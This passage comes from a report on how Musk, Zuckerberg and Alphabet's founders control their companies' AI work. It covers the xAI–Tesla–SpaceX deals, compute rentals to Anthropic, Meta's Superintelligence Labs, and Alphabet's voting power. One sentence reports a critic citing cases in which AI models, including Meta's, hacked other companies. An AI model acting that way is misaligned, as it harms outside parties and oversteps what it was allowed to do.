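| xAI's purchases from Tesla | none listed | 191 | 506 | 303 |
| SpaceX's purchases from Tesla | 11 | 4 | 147 | 4 |
| Tesla's purchases from xAI and X | none listed | 0.5 | 6 | 1.1 |
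| xAI's lease payments to Valor | none listed | none listed | 885 | 1,917 |

xAI bought $1 billion of goods and services from Tesla in 28 months. SpaceX does not itemize them, but most were probably Megapacks, the container-sized batteries that xAI uses to steady the power supply of its data centers in Memphis. These sales helped Tesla if it charged xAI what it charged everyone else. SpaceX states that its own contracts with Tesla are at least as favorable to SpaceX as a stranger would get. It gives no such assurance about xAI's purchases, which were six times as large, and a promise that SpaceX did not overpay would not show that Tesla charged enough.

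The largest of these contracts are with Valor Equity Partners, the investment firm of Antonio Gracias, a SpaceX director. Under three leases, an xAI subsidiary will pay Valor a total of $20.2 billion for computing equipment, which is some of the hardware xAI uses to train its models. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Valor's funds also own SpaceX stock, so Gracias has an interest on both sides of the leases.

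Since the listing, SpaceX's policy has required its audit committee to review new insider deals worth more than $120,000, and a member with an interest in a deal may not vote on it. The company signed the Valor leases before that policy existed.

### Two investments of $2 billion

The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that SpaceX had agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI, as part of a $5 billion sale of xAI stock. Musk had most of the votes at both companies, so the other shareholders could not have outvoted him.

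Tesla shareholders did get to vote on an investment in xAI. One of them proposed that the board authorize it, and Tesla held an advisory vote at its annual meeting on November 6, 2025. The board made no recommendation. About 1.06 billion votes were in favor and 916 million against, with 473 million abstentions. Support was 54 percent of the votes for or against, but Tesla includes abstentions in the total, which lowered it to 43 percent, and the proposal failed.

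On January 16, 2026, ten weeks after the advisory vote, Tesla agreed to buy about $2 billion of xAI's preferred stock without holding a second vote. It said it was investing on the same market terms as other investors in the round. The advisory vote did not bind the board, and so many shareholders abstained that the result could be interpreted as support or opposition.

SpaceX's filing shows that Tesla held 18,990,195 SpaceX shares in May 2026. Tesla could have received all of them in exchange for 26.5 million xAI shares, which would have cost almost exactly $2 billion at $75.46 each, the price in xAI's last funding round. Tesla evidently paid the same price as outside investors. It signed the investment agreement 17 days before SpaceX bought xAI, and by June its stake was worth about $2.56 billion at SpaceX's listing price.

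The investment made money for Tesla but gave it almost no say over xAI. Tesla holds about 0.14 percent of SpaceX's stock, in shares that carry one vote each.

### Engineers and joint projects

Musk was lending staff between his companies before xAI existed. When he bought Twitter in October 2022, he brought in more than 50 Tesla employees, mostly engineers on its driver-assistance software, according to CNBC. He later testified that they had volunteered and helped outside working hours.

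With xAI, the staff moves became permanent. In April 2024 Ethan Knight, who worked on computer vision at Tesla, left for xAI. Musk wrote on X that Knight had been about to join OpenAI, and that OpenAI had been recruiting Tesla's engineers with very large pay offers. If Knight was leaving Tesla anyway, Tesla lost nothing by his going to xAI instead. But Musk was responsible for Tesla's pay offers, and he did not explain why Tesla could not match what xAI offered.

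Musk's companies can also work together on joint projects without transferring staff. Macrohard began in 2025 as an xAI project to build software that does office work. In March 2026 Musk presented it as a joint project under Tesla's investment agreement with xAI. Grok would do the planning, and a smaller model running on Tesla's own chip would read the screen and operate the keyboard and mouse.

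That month he also announced Terafab, a plan for Tesla and SpaceX to make chips together in Austin, Texas, with a goal of a terawatt of computing capacity a year. The chips would go into Tesla's cars and robots and SpaceX's data centers in orbit. One of Musk's stock grants at SpaceX depends on building such data centers, so any money or engineering Tesla puts into chips for them would bring him closer to a reward that Tesla's shareholders do not share.

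### The Tesla suit over xAI

Some Tesla shareholders argue that xAI should have belonged to Tesla from the beginning. On June 13, 2024, a pension fund for bakers and truck drivers in Cleveland and two individual investors filed a derivative suit in the Delaware Court of Chancery. They accused Musk of founding a competitor and supplying it with Tesla's engineers and Nvidia processors, and they accused Tesla's directors of letting him. They asked the court to make Musk give Tesla his stake in xAI.

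The claim rests on Delaware's corporate opportunity rule, which bars an officer or director from taking a business opportunity for himself if the company can afford it, it falls within the company's line of business, the company has an interest or reasonable expectation in it, and taking it would put him in conflict with his duties. The leading case, *Guth v. Loft* (1939), concerned the president of a candy company who acquired Pepsi-Cola for himself and built it up with his employer's money, staff and premises. The Delaware Supreme Court awarded his Pepsi shares to the candy company.

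The resemblance to xAI is strongest in the use of staff and equipment. It is harder to settle whether building a general AI model was Tesla's business. Musk had long told investors to value Tesla as an AI company, which helps the plaintiffs, but Tesla has never sold a chatbot. Musk can also argue that xAI was too expensive for Tesla. The AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, while Tesla's net profit was about $3.8 billion. The plaintiffs can answer that Tesla had more than $40 billion in cash and short-term investments and later put $2 billion into xAI when Musk wanted the money.

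The suit had not gone to trial when Tesla made that investment. SpaceX has since bought xAI, which complicates the remedy because Musk's xAI shares have become SpaceX shares. If a court ordered Musk to give Tesla any ten-vote shares he received for xAI, they would convert to one-vote shares, so Tesla would get their full economic value but only a tenth of their votes. Even if he had to give up every ten-vote share that SpaceX issued for xAI, he would keep nearly 80 percent of SpaceX's votes.

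A new suit of this kind would be harder to bring. On the day the Cleveland fund sued, Tesla's shareholders voted to move the company to Texas, and in May 2025 Tesla adopted the same 3 percent ownership requirement for derivative suits that SpaceX later chose. Shareholders who wanted to bring a derivative suit over the 2026 investment would need to hold, alone or together, tens of billions of dollars' worth of Tesla stock.

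At SpaceX, the charter's waiver of business opportunities would defeat most such claims before a court considered the question of loyalty. SpaceX also promises to cover a director against claims that he breached his duty by pursuing such an opportunity. The waiver has an exception for opportunities offered to a director solely in his SpaceX role, but it would rarely help shareholders. Musk also runs Tesla and several other ventures, so he could nearly always argue that an idea for a new AI business did not reach him solely through SpaceX.

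The waiver covers only duties owed to SpaceX, so if Musk started another AI company, Tesla's shareholders could still accuse him of taking something that belonged to Tesla.

### Renting chips to Anthropic

Musk also decides how much of xAI's compute to keep for Grok. In May 2026 SpaceX agreed to rent capacity to Anthropic, the maker of Claude and a direct competitor of xAI, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported that the fee would be lower in May and June while capacity grew. By June the deal covered about 325,000 Nvidia processors, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's comparison of the two companies' filings. At the full fee, that is roughly $3,850 a month per processor, or a little over $5 an hour.

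The original announcement covered all of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis with more than 220,000 processors. According to Bloomberg reporting cited in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX had struggled to connect it to its other sites because data took too long to travel between them and the chips did not match. A large training run spreads its work over many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow link can hold up all of them. Grok may therefore have lost less than the number of processors suggests.

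That explanation fits Colossus 1 better than the rest of the deal. By the time SpaceX published the terms, Anthropic was also renting capacity at Colossus II, where xAI was training Grok 5, according to a prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026). SpaceX was therefore renting a competitor part of the site that its own next model depended on.

SpaceX wanted to be able to take the chips back. Musk wrote on X in May that SpaceX had asked for the short lease, and the original contract let either side end it on 90 days' notice after the first three months. On June 1, SpaceX told the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily rent the capacity to someone else or use it for its own models.

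The two companies have since enlarged the deal and made it harder to leave. Anthropic disclosed in October, in its stock listing documents, that it would pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion in total, and about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity was delivered, which it expected in December. Neither side can give the required 90 days' notice before January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so SpaceX cannot recover the first group of chips before about April 2027. That delay would matter little in an ordinary year, but if capability doubled every two weeks in a takeoff, it would double six times during the notice period alone.

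Musk could pressure Anthropic, a competitor, by threatening to end the lease, but Anthropic could also hurt him by leaving. One unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, supplied about $5 billion, or 34.5 percent, of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. That was two-thirds of the revenue of SpaceX's AI business, which develops Grok.

By late November SpaceX was also renting chips to Google, and Musk had begun to treat xAI's own use of them as a cost. He warned engineers that they could be fired for wasting processors and that renting them out might earn more than developing new AI, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). He also sidelined some internal projects, including the image and video generator Grok Imagine.

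Udinmwen reports that these rentals bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue. That was probably not yet true in the third quarter, when the whole AI business, including X and Grok, brought in 52 percent. If X and Grok earned only as much as they had a year earlier, rentals made up at most about 46 percent. But Anthropic's payments were still rising, so rentals may have passed half by the end of the year.

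The rules SpaceX adopted for deals with insiders now require special review of a battery order from Tesla above $120,000. The Anthropic lease, the largest transfer of compute away from Grok, did not need that review because Anthropic is not an insider.

### Musk's votes at Tesla

Musk has said that his plans for AI at Tesla depend on his voting power there. On January 15, 2024, when he owned about 13 percent of the stock, he wrote on X that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 percent of the votes, and would otherwise rather build such products elsewhere. He wanted enough votes to be influential, but "not so much that I can't be overturned". He said he would have accepted super-voting shares but had heard that Tesla could not introduce them after going public.

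He had founded xAI ten months earlier. The post reads as a threat by Tesla's chief executive to withhold its most promising business unless shareholders gave him more power. It also gave the plaintiffs in the xAI suit evidence that Musk thought he could place AI products in either company. A more sympathetic reading is that he feared activist investors might remove him and then control very capable robots. But his stated reason does not fit SpaceX, where he took 82 percent and a charter that protects him from dismissal. Semafor's *SpaceX IPO filing lays out Musk's interplanetary manifesto* noted the contrast in May 2026 and said the filing had raised speculation about a purchase of Tesla soon after the listing.

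Musk had asked for a quarter of Tesla's votes, and the board tried to meet his demand with a pay award. Shareholders approved it in November 2025 with more than 75 percent of the votes cast. Musk can earn up to about 424 million shares in twelve steps, as Tesla's market value rises from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion and the company meets targets such as delivering a million robots. If he earned them all, he would have roughly a quarter of the votes.

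The Tesla award gives Musk votes much more slowly than his SpaceX grants do, because he can vote each group of Tesla shares only once he has earned it, while SpaceX let him vote his restricted shares immediately. Tesla also needed other shareholders to approve the award, whereas SpaceX's board granted his shares when he already held a majority of the votes.

### The merger talks with Tesla

A merger with SpaceX would have given Musk the control over Tesla that the pay award offers only gradually. Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* that both companies confirmed in October 2026 that they had formed special committees to discuss a merger, though Musk cautioned that it was not certain. According to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026), SpaceX's committee was assessing a combination, while Tesla's had the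 wider task of reviewing closer ties between the companies.

The committees mattered because Musk would have gained from a low price for Tesla. He owned about 48 percent of SpaceX's stock, some of it not yet earned, and about 20 percent of Tesla's. For every $100 billion of value that the terms shifted from Tesla's shareholders to SpaceX's, he would have lost about $20 billion on his Tesla stock and gained about $48 billion on his SpaceX stock.

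Musk's votes in the merged company can be estimated from the share counts. SpaceX has about 13 billion shares and roughly 69 billion votes, of which Musk has about 57 billion. If SpaceX had bought Tesla with new one-vote shares, he would have received a fifth of them.

| Tesla's value compared with SpaceX's | Musk's share of the votes | Share held by Tesla's other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 77% | 7% |
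| Equal | 72% | 13% |
| Double | 65% | 22% |

Musk would have lost his majority only if Tesla had been worth more than five times as much as SpaceX. Tesla's other shareholders, who hold about four-fifths of its votes today, would have become a small minority in a company that could not force him out.

Musk outvotes SpaceX's other shareholders, so they could not have blocked the deal. Tesla's shareholders could have, because a merger needed approval from holders of more than half of all its shares. If Musk voted a fifth of the stock in favor, he would have needed the votes of just over 30 percent of the stock from other shareholders, and unvoted shares would have counted against him. The 2025 proposal to invest in xAI had won the votes of only about a third of all Tesla shares.

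The question never reached them because the merger talks failed. The companies announced on December 7, 2026, that their committees could not agree on valuation and other terms, according to ABC News' *SpaceX, Tesla end merger talks after failing to agree on valuation* (2026). Tesla's shares fell more than 8 percent in early trading, while SpaceX's rose about 2 percent before the market opened. Both committees have disbanded, according to Stumpf's *Tesla And SpaceX Aren't Merging After All*, which adds that analysts thought Tesla's high valuation may have played a part.

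The merger's collapse is some evidence that independent directors can stop Musk from combining his companies, but weaker evidence that Tesla's directors protected its shareholders from him. The fall in Tesla's price suggests that investors had expected the merger to benefit Tesla, so SpaceX's committee may have been the one that refused to pay. It is also not known how much Musk wanted the deal on the terms available.

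Tesla remains the only large company in Musk's AI work where other shareholders could outvote him. He can still combine its engineers, chips and factories with xAI's through contracts that do not need a shareholder vote, such as those for Macrohard and Terafab.

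## How Zuckerberg reorganized Meta's AI work

Zuckerberg controls only Meta, so he redirected its AI program by buying, hiring and reorganizing within the company, whereas Musk can move chips and engineers between several companies. Between April 2025 and October 2026, Zuckerberg replaced the program's leaders and nearly doubled Meta's capital spending two years in a row, without a shareholder vote on any of these changes.

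### Llama 4

On April 5, 2025, Meta released Llama 4, the newest in a family of language models whose weights anyone could download. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, calls it "deeply disappointing" and its predecessor, Llama 3, the most competitive of the series. In May Meta postponed Behemoth, the largest version of Llama 4, which was still training when Meta announced it.

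A Meta executive told Big Technology that the company had fallen behind because it lacked the exploratory research that other labs had kept going. It trailed on reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before answering, and on mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text. The executive said Zuckerberg had treated AI as one of many bets until then, but afterwards treated it as "foundational to the entire company" and concentrated on getting the compute and researchers it needed.

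Zuckerberg also asked outsiders for advice, including Alexandr Wang, then 28, whose company Scale AI prepared training data for other developers' models. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) reports that the two spoke for about 44 minutes that April, and that two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. Wang advised hiring a few exceptional people and being willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg has said he was unhappy with Meta's direction after Llama 4 and was prepared to rebuild the team.

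### The Scale AI purchase

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale, valuing the company at about $29 billion. Wang left Scale to become Meta's first chief AI officer. CTech described the deal as effectively buying his commitment. Wang has since said the deal took five or six weeks from the first call, according to Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026), a Chinese translation of an interview with him.

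Meta did not need its shareholders' approval for the deal. Nasdaq generally requires a listed company to hold a shareholder vote on an acquisition only if it pays with new stock equal to at least 20 percent of its existing shares. Meta paid cash, and the price was less than 1 percent of its market value.

Meta's shareholders held their annual meeting on May 28, 2025, while the two companies were negotiating. They approved a new stock plan for employees, which was the closest they came to a vote on the hiring campaign. They also held an advisory vote on executive pay, which takes place every three years, but it covered only the top officers, not researchers.

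The directors' role is harder to establish. In Meta's 2026 proxy statement, Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director, wrote that the board had overseen investments in "key talent and technologies" and "key strategic and financial transactions". He did not mention the Scale purchase by name or any proposal that the board had rejected or changed.

### Zuckerberg's recruiting

Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting himself, writing directly to researchers and inviting some of them to his homes. Meta hired from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior hires could expect sums like that.

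The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that it could have been worth up to $1.5 billion over six years, a description Meta disputed. Tulloch turned it down but joined Meta that October.

Meta could not recruit Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. He chose to keep his startup, Safe Superintelligence, independent despite interest from large companies, CTech reported. Meta instead hired Daniel Gross, his co-founder at the startup.

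Meta put its new researchers in a group of about 50 called TBD Lab, which Zuckerberg compared to a boat where everyone has to row. Some recruits left almost at once. Ethan Knight, the engineer who had left Tesla for xAI in 2024, resigned after less than a month and went back to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). Shengjia Zhao, who had helped create ChatGPT, threatened to return to OpenAI within days of arriving, and Meta soon made him chief scientist of the new lab, according to *Zuckerberg's AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave*.

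### From the June memo to LeCun's departure

On June 30, 2025, less than three weeks after the Scale purchase, Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs in a memo to staff, as Fortune (2025) reported. It included the teams building Meta's models and AI products, its long-standing research lab, FAIR, and a new lab for the next generation of models. Wang would lead the organization with Nat Friedman, the former chief executive of GitHub. In the memo, which Invest24 reposted, Zuckerberg called Wang "the most impressive founder of his generation".

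Wang split the organization into four groups on August 19. TBD Lab would train the largest models, and the other three would handle research, products and infrastructure. Established leaders also lost authority in the split. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, lost oversight of generative AI. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had led the Llama work, did not get a group to run. Yann LeCun remained chief AI scientist at FAIR but now reported to Wang.

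Meta was already considering cuts to its AI staff that August. On October 22 Wang announced that Meta would cut about 600 AI jobs, mostly in FAIR and the product and infrastructure groups. He exempted TBD Lab, which was still hiring. He argued that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to make a decision.

LeCun announced on November 19 that he was leaving to start his own company. He had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on neural networks, and had led Meta's AI research lab from its founding in 2013 until 2018, when he became chief AI scientist. He had long argued that language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence, but Zuckerberg was spending more on them than ever. In January 2026 LeCun told the Financial Times that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in Llama 4 and had sidelined the whole generative AI group. He also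 said Wang had no research experience. LeCun was running a rival company by then, but his account of Zuckerberg's reaction matches what Zuckerberg and the Meta executive have said.

| Step | Date | Who decided | Directors' reported part | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase of 49% of Scale AI | June 2025 | Zuckerberg | General oversight of large transactions | Five or six weeks from the first call |
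| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 30 | Zuckerberg | None | Under three weeks after the purchase |
| Division into four groups | August 19 | Wang | None | Seven weeks after the memo |
| About 600 job cuts | October 22 | Wang | None | Nine weeks after the division |
| LeCun's departure | November 19 | LeCun | None | Under five months after the memo |

Zuckerberg made the early decisions and delegated most of the later ones to Wang, whom he had just hired. Yet Libbey recalls Zuckerberg telling an audience in 2025 that he basically didn't believe in delegation.

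### Spending and the share price

Meta's capital spending rose from $39.2 billion in 2024, about 24 percent of its revenue, to $72.2 billion in 2025, about 36 percent. By mid-October 2026 the company expected to spend $130 billion to $145 billion that year. Most of the money went into data centers and chips.

When Zuckerberg asked Wang at the end of 2025 whether the AI bet would work, Wang could offer only a gut judgment, according to ifeng's *扎克伯格承认AI豪赌没底* (2026), a Chinese report of a Bloomberg story. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, took Wang aside several times at an executive gathering in Hawaii and told him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", as Wang recounted in the interview that Witman covers. Wang and Zuckerberg both joked about the warnings afterwards. Neither said she had asked Zuckerberg to spend less.

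Meta's shares fell 11 percent on October 30, 2025, the day after the company said its spending would grow by much more in 2026 than in 2025. Meta had also reported a tax charge of about $16 billion, but analysts mostly blamed the spending for the drop. The company lost more than $200 billion in market value, including nearly $30 billion from Zuckerberg's own stake.

Witman writes that investors have reacted badly to each increase in spending, but January 2026 was an exception. Meta forecast spending of $115 billion to $135 billion that month, a range also given in JBizNews' *Meet Alexandr Wang, Mark Zuckerberg's Right-Hand Man Unleashing AI Across Meta*. Its shares rose about 10 percent because advertising revenue was growing faster than expected. Investors sold again in late April, when Meta raised the top of the range to $145 billion. They seem to have tolerated the spending while advertising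 was paying for it.

Shareholders could question the spending at the annual meeting in May 2026, but no ballot item let them limit it. According to Barchart, Li told them Meta had not bought back any stock for two quarters because AI investment was its highest priority for capital. Zuckerberg said he did not run the company to hit a target profit margin. Asked whether Meta might rent out computing power, he said this was "definitely on the table" but that Meta believed it could use all the capacity it was building.

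### The letters on superintelligence

Zuckerberg has announced Meta's main changes in AI policy in essays under his own name. In July 2024 he argued in one that open-source AI, meaning models with downloadable weights, was the path forward for developers and for Meta. On July 30, 2025, a month after creating Meta Superintelligence Labs, he published a letter on "personal superintelligence", AI that helps individuals pursue their own goals. In it he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (Nolan 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*).

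SiliconANGLE (2025) took the letter to mean that Meta would keep superintelligence proprietary. That would be consistent with a 2024 interview in which Zuckerberg said he had not committed to releasing everything Meta built. But many outside developers had built products on Llama, and they learned of the change from the letter.

Meta championed open models in 2024, but it did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, the new organization's first model, when the model launched in April 2026. That August Zuckerberg announced that some open releases would resume. Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and promised those of a version of Muse Spark 1.2. It has so far kept its stronger Muse Wonder models closed.

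Zuckerberg gave directors a formal role in approving release criteria only in the August 2026 essay, which assigned it to a new independent board committee. Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, called this a meaningful internal check but not a surrender of control. Heath thinks the real test will be whether the committee can stop a release when commercial pressure is highest.

Zuckerberg told Heath that he wrote the essay partly to attract recruits and that he wanted people to understand his values before Meta's much stronger models arrived. The essay followed a Wall Street Journal op-ed in July, in which he asked whether superintelligence would be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). In both, he called for giving everyone access. He argued that most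 other labs build AI for companies and governments, so if those labs led, large institutions would gain power over individuals.

Zuckerberg also expects that every competitive lab will have to devote substantial compute to AI that improves itself or fall behind. He proposed that Meta and others build enough capacity to keep up while still directing the "significant majority" of intelligence toward people's own goals. The essay leaves Meta to decide how to divide its compute between the two purposes. Meta would also use such systems itself, and Zuckerberg said in his Cheeky Pint interview that superintelligence would "allow us to run the company better".

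Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants a pause in advanced AI development, responded to Zuckerberg's essay by asking why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable than people. He pointed to recent cases in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future agreed with Zuckerberg about open-source AI but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objected that the essay's policy proposals closely matched Meta's commercial interests, and that the essay treated safety as a question of who holds power over AI while neglecting whether anyone can control it.

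### Meta Compute and the Muse agent

In January 2026 Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute, a group to plan and build the company's data centers. He said Meta intended to build tens of gigawatts of capacity this decade and eventually hundreds. Gross was one of its first leaders. Dina Powell McCormick, who had previously served on the board that oversees Zuckerberg, had become a co-lead by April.

The Muse agent is the best-documented case of the directors seeing an AI plan early. By February 2026, Wang and Friedman had spent weeks using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use email, photos and other software on its user's behalf. Each wrote to the board arguing that Meta should build something similar for ordinary people. Their team made a prototype within one or two weeks and demonstrated it to the directors. In the interview translated by Huxiu, Wang did not describe the directors choosing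 between alternatives. His account suggests that the executives had already chosen a direction and were informing the board.

Zuckerberg was also one of the first users. He had OpenClaw watch video of his mixed martial arts training and correct his technique, and he later used Muse the same way. He told Cheeky Pint that this had become a test of the product. Wang, sitting beside him, said he hadn't known that and added, "So noted."

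The agent then took seven months to finish because the prototype failed too often. Its team of fewer than 200 people listed more than a hundred things that a good personal agent should do and set a minimum score for each. Meta launched the app on September 8, after a version of Muse Spark 1.3 became the first model to meet every minimum. Users downloaded it more than 2.5 million times in about two weeks. In October, eighteen months after Llama 4, Meta released Muse Wonder, the new organization's first model that the company ranked with the best in the industry.

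Meta also reorganized far beyond the labs. By June 2026 it had laid off 8,000 employees, about a tenth of its staff, and moved another 7,000 to AI teams, according to *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams* (Chandler, 2026). About 6,500 engineers worked in a group called Applied AI. *Mark Zuckerberg Faces Andrew Bosworth Criticism Over 'Atrocious' AI Rollout* (Cole, 2026) reported that in June Bosworth called the company's AI rollout "atrocious", and Zuckerberg and other executives promised fixes.

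Wang reports directly to Zuckerberg, as do Bosworth and Li. More than 200 researchers report to Wang with no managers in between, so they are two steps from Zuckerberg. This short chain makes it easier for him to learn what his researchers are doing and to change it. It also leaves few people who could slow down his instructions before they reach those who train the models.

### What control made possible

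How quickly Zuckerberg corrected course after Llama 4 is the best argument for his control. He had a new AI organization twelve weeks after the model's release, and he kept funding it through a year of doubts about whether Meta could compete. He has described this persistence as his advantage over rivals. In a magazine profile quoted in the Huxiu interview, he said that he would not lose control of Meta and did not need to raise more money, so he could keep going for a very long time. But by late October Meta was planning to raise up to $95 billion, mostly through non-voting shares, which protect his voting majority.

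A chief executive without voting control could have done some of this just as quickly. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the startup Inflection AI and put its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, in charge of Microsoft's consumer AI. Microsoft's own chief executive, Satya Nadella, owns a tiny fraction of its stock. Voting control probably mattered more afterwards, when Meta's shares fell and Zuckerberg could raise spending again without fearing for his job.

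Zuckerberg's voting majority also protects him when he makes mistakes. Meta spent tens of billions of dollars on the metaverse, a network of virtual worlds that few people wanted to use. In 2025 its Reality Labs division, which makes virtual reality headsets and smart glasses, still accounted for 18 percent of the company's costs, or about $21 billion. His majority also did not prevent Meta from falling behind with Llama 4, though it later helped him fix that problem.

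People at Meta could disagree with Zuckerberg in public, but none of them had the authority to overrule him. Li warned of a financial disaster, Bosworth criticized the rollout, and LeCun disagreed about the science. Platformer reports that Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, was among more than 1,100 employees of AI companies who signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to prepare a framework for slowing AI development. A few weeks later, Zuckerberg published his essay warning against slower American releases.

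Zuckerberg depended on these people staying, but they could leave. *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that Wang had begun to get results by June 2026 but faced criticism over his experience and trouble with the early research. Tulloch left in September 2026 after less than a year, having delayed his departure until Muse launched, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026). *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that Meta hired Metz in August, after he had already moved from Thinking Machines back to OpenAI that year. Zuckerberg's voting control does not let him stop researchers from leaving and taking what they know with them.

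Meta agreed to pay $2 billion for Manus, a startup with Chinese roots that makes AI agents, but China blocked the deal, according to The Pragmatic Engineer.

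## Alphabet: two founders with the votes and a hired chief executive

Zuckerberg can change Meta's AI program as chief executive and outvote any shareholder who objects. No one at Alphabet has both powers, because Pichai is chief executive while Page and Brin hold the controlling votes. The founders' votes decide a question only when both agree.

### If Page and Brin disagreed

Alphabet's 2026 proxy statement lists Page's 27.4 percent of the votes and Brin's 25.3 percent separately and mentions no voting agreement between them. If they voted against each other, Page would need about 48 percent of everyone else's votes to win, and Brin about 52 percent. Turnout at the June 2026 level would barely change those figures.

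The proxy lists only a few of the holders who would decide the matter. The largest are the fund managers Vanguard and BlackRock, in that order. John Doerr, a venture capitalist who has been a director since 1999, holds 22 million Class B shares through a family trust.

| Outside holder | Share of all votes |
|---|---|
| Vanguard's funds | 3.5% |
| BlackRock | 2.5% |
| John Doerr | 1.6% |
| Other Class B holders | 4.6% |
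| All other Class A holders | 35.1% |

The two fund managers' figures come from filings made in 2024. BlackRock could itself vote only nine-tenths of its shares, and Vanguard stopped reporting its funds' shares as a single block in January 2026. Even with the support of Doerr, the other Class B holders and both fund managers, Page would have just under 40 percent of the votes. He would still have to persuade many pension funds, smaller fund managers and individual investors.

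The Shapley-Shubik index, a measure of voting power from game theory, shows how much the founders' power depends on whether they vote together. It measures how often each shareholder supplies the votes that complete a majority when shareholders join a coalition in random order. If the outside holders are treated as many small shareholders, Page scores about 27 percent, Brin 23 percent and the outside holders together 50 percent. If the founders always vote together, they jointly score 100 percent, as Zuckerberg does alone.

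A split between the founders would favor the directors and chief executive already in office. Removing a director between elections takes a majority of all the votes, which neither founder has alone. A director who fails to win a majority at the annual meeting must offer to resign, but two independent directors, Hennessy and the Caltech professor Frances Arnold, review the offer first. A founder who wanted a new board or chief executive would therefore need support from outsiders, while the other founder would only need to block the change.

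The founders could also lose their joint majority by selling. Each Class B share they sold would take ten votes from them and give one to the buyer, so they would fall below half after selling about 71 million of their 748 million. When Google filed to go public in 2004, each held about 38.5 million shares, equal to about 770 million after the 2022 stock split. Page has since parted with about half of his and Brin with slightly more. Brin disclosed in May 2025 that he had given away about $700 million of Alphabet stock. They still have a majority because other early shareholders gave up their Class B stock much faster.

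Delaware law also treats Page and Brin differently from Zuckerberg. Under the 2025 rules, neither is a controlling shareholder on his own, because each has less than a third of the votes. They count as a controlling group only if they have an "agreement, arrangement, or understanding" to act together. A shareholder suing over a deal that benefited Brin alone would have to prove they had one. Years of voting alike might suggest an understanding, but shareholders can vote alike without having agreed to.

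### The board and its committees

Alphabet's board has ten members, and all but Page, Brin and Pichai are independent. It met eight times in 2025. Outside shareholders have sometimes objected to Page's seat. In 2025, 19 percent of the votes cast went against him, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*. The founders cast most of the other votes, so more than half of the Class A votes probably opposed him. Opposition fell to 2 percent in 2026.

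The Executive Committee is the only standing committee on which the founders sit. Page chairs it, and Brin and Pichai are the other members. Its job is to act on "certain high-level business and strategic matters" and to help the board and senior managers consider them. The founders outnumber the chief executive two to one and no independent director is present, so it would be the obvious place to give him instructions on AI. The committee did not meet in 2025, but the founders can talk to Pichai whenever they like, so the lack of meetings shows only that they did not use the formal channel.

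The Risk and Compliance Committee, which the board created in October 2025, has the same three members as the Audit Committee: Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington. It reviews legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, and it can investigate with access to all of Alphabet's records, facilities and employees. Its listed duties do not include approving model releases, a power Meta has promised to its own new committee. The full board of ten directors has kept oversight of AI's strategic risks.

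Directors may attend any committee's meetings, so Page and Brin could sit in on a discussion of AI risk. The independent directors also meet without them.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. Page, then Google's chief executive, led the deal himself, according to the technology site Recode. DeepMind's founders made it a condition that Google set up an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. They also said Google had agreed not to use the technology for military purposes. Google never named the ethics board's members.

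In March 2019 Hal Hodson reported in 1843, a magazine published by The Economist, that the companies had signed a contract giving the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. AGI means AI that matches people across nearly all kinds of thinking. If the contract worked as Hodson described, neither Pichai nor the founders could have commanded such a system without the board's consent. Neither company has published the contract.

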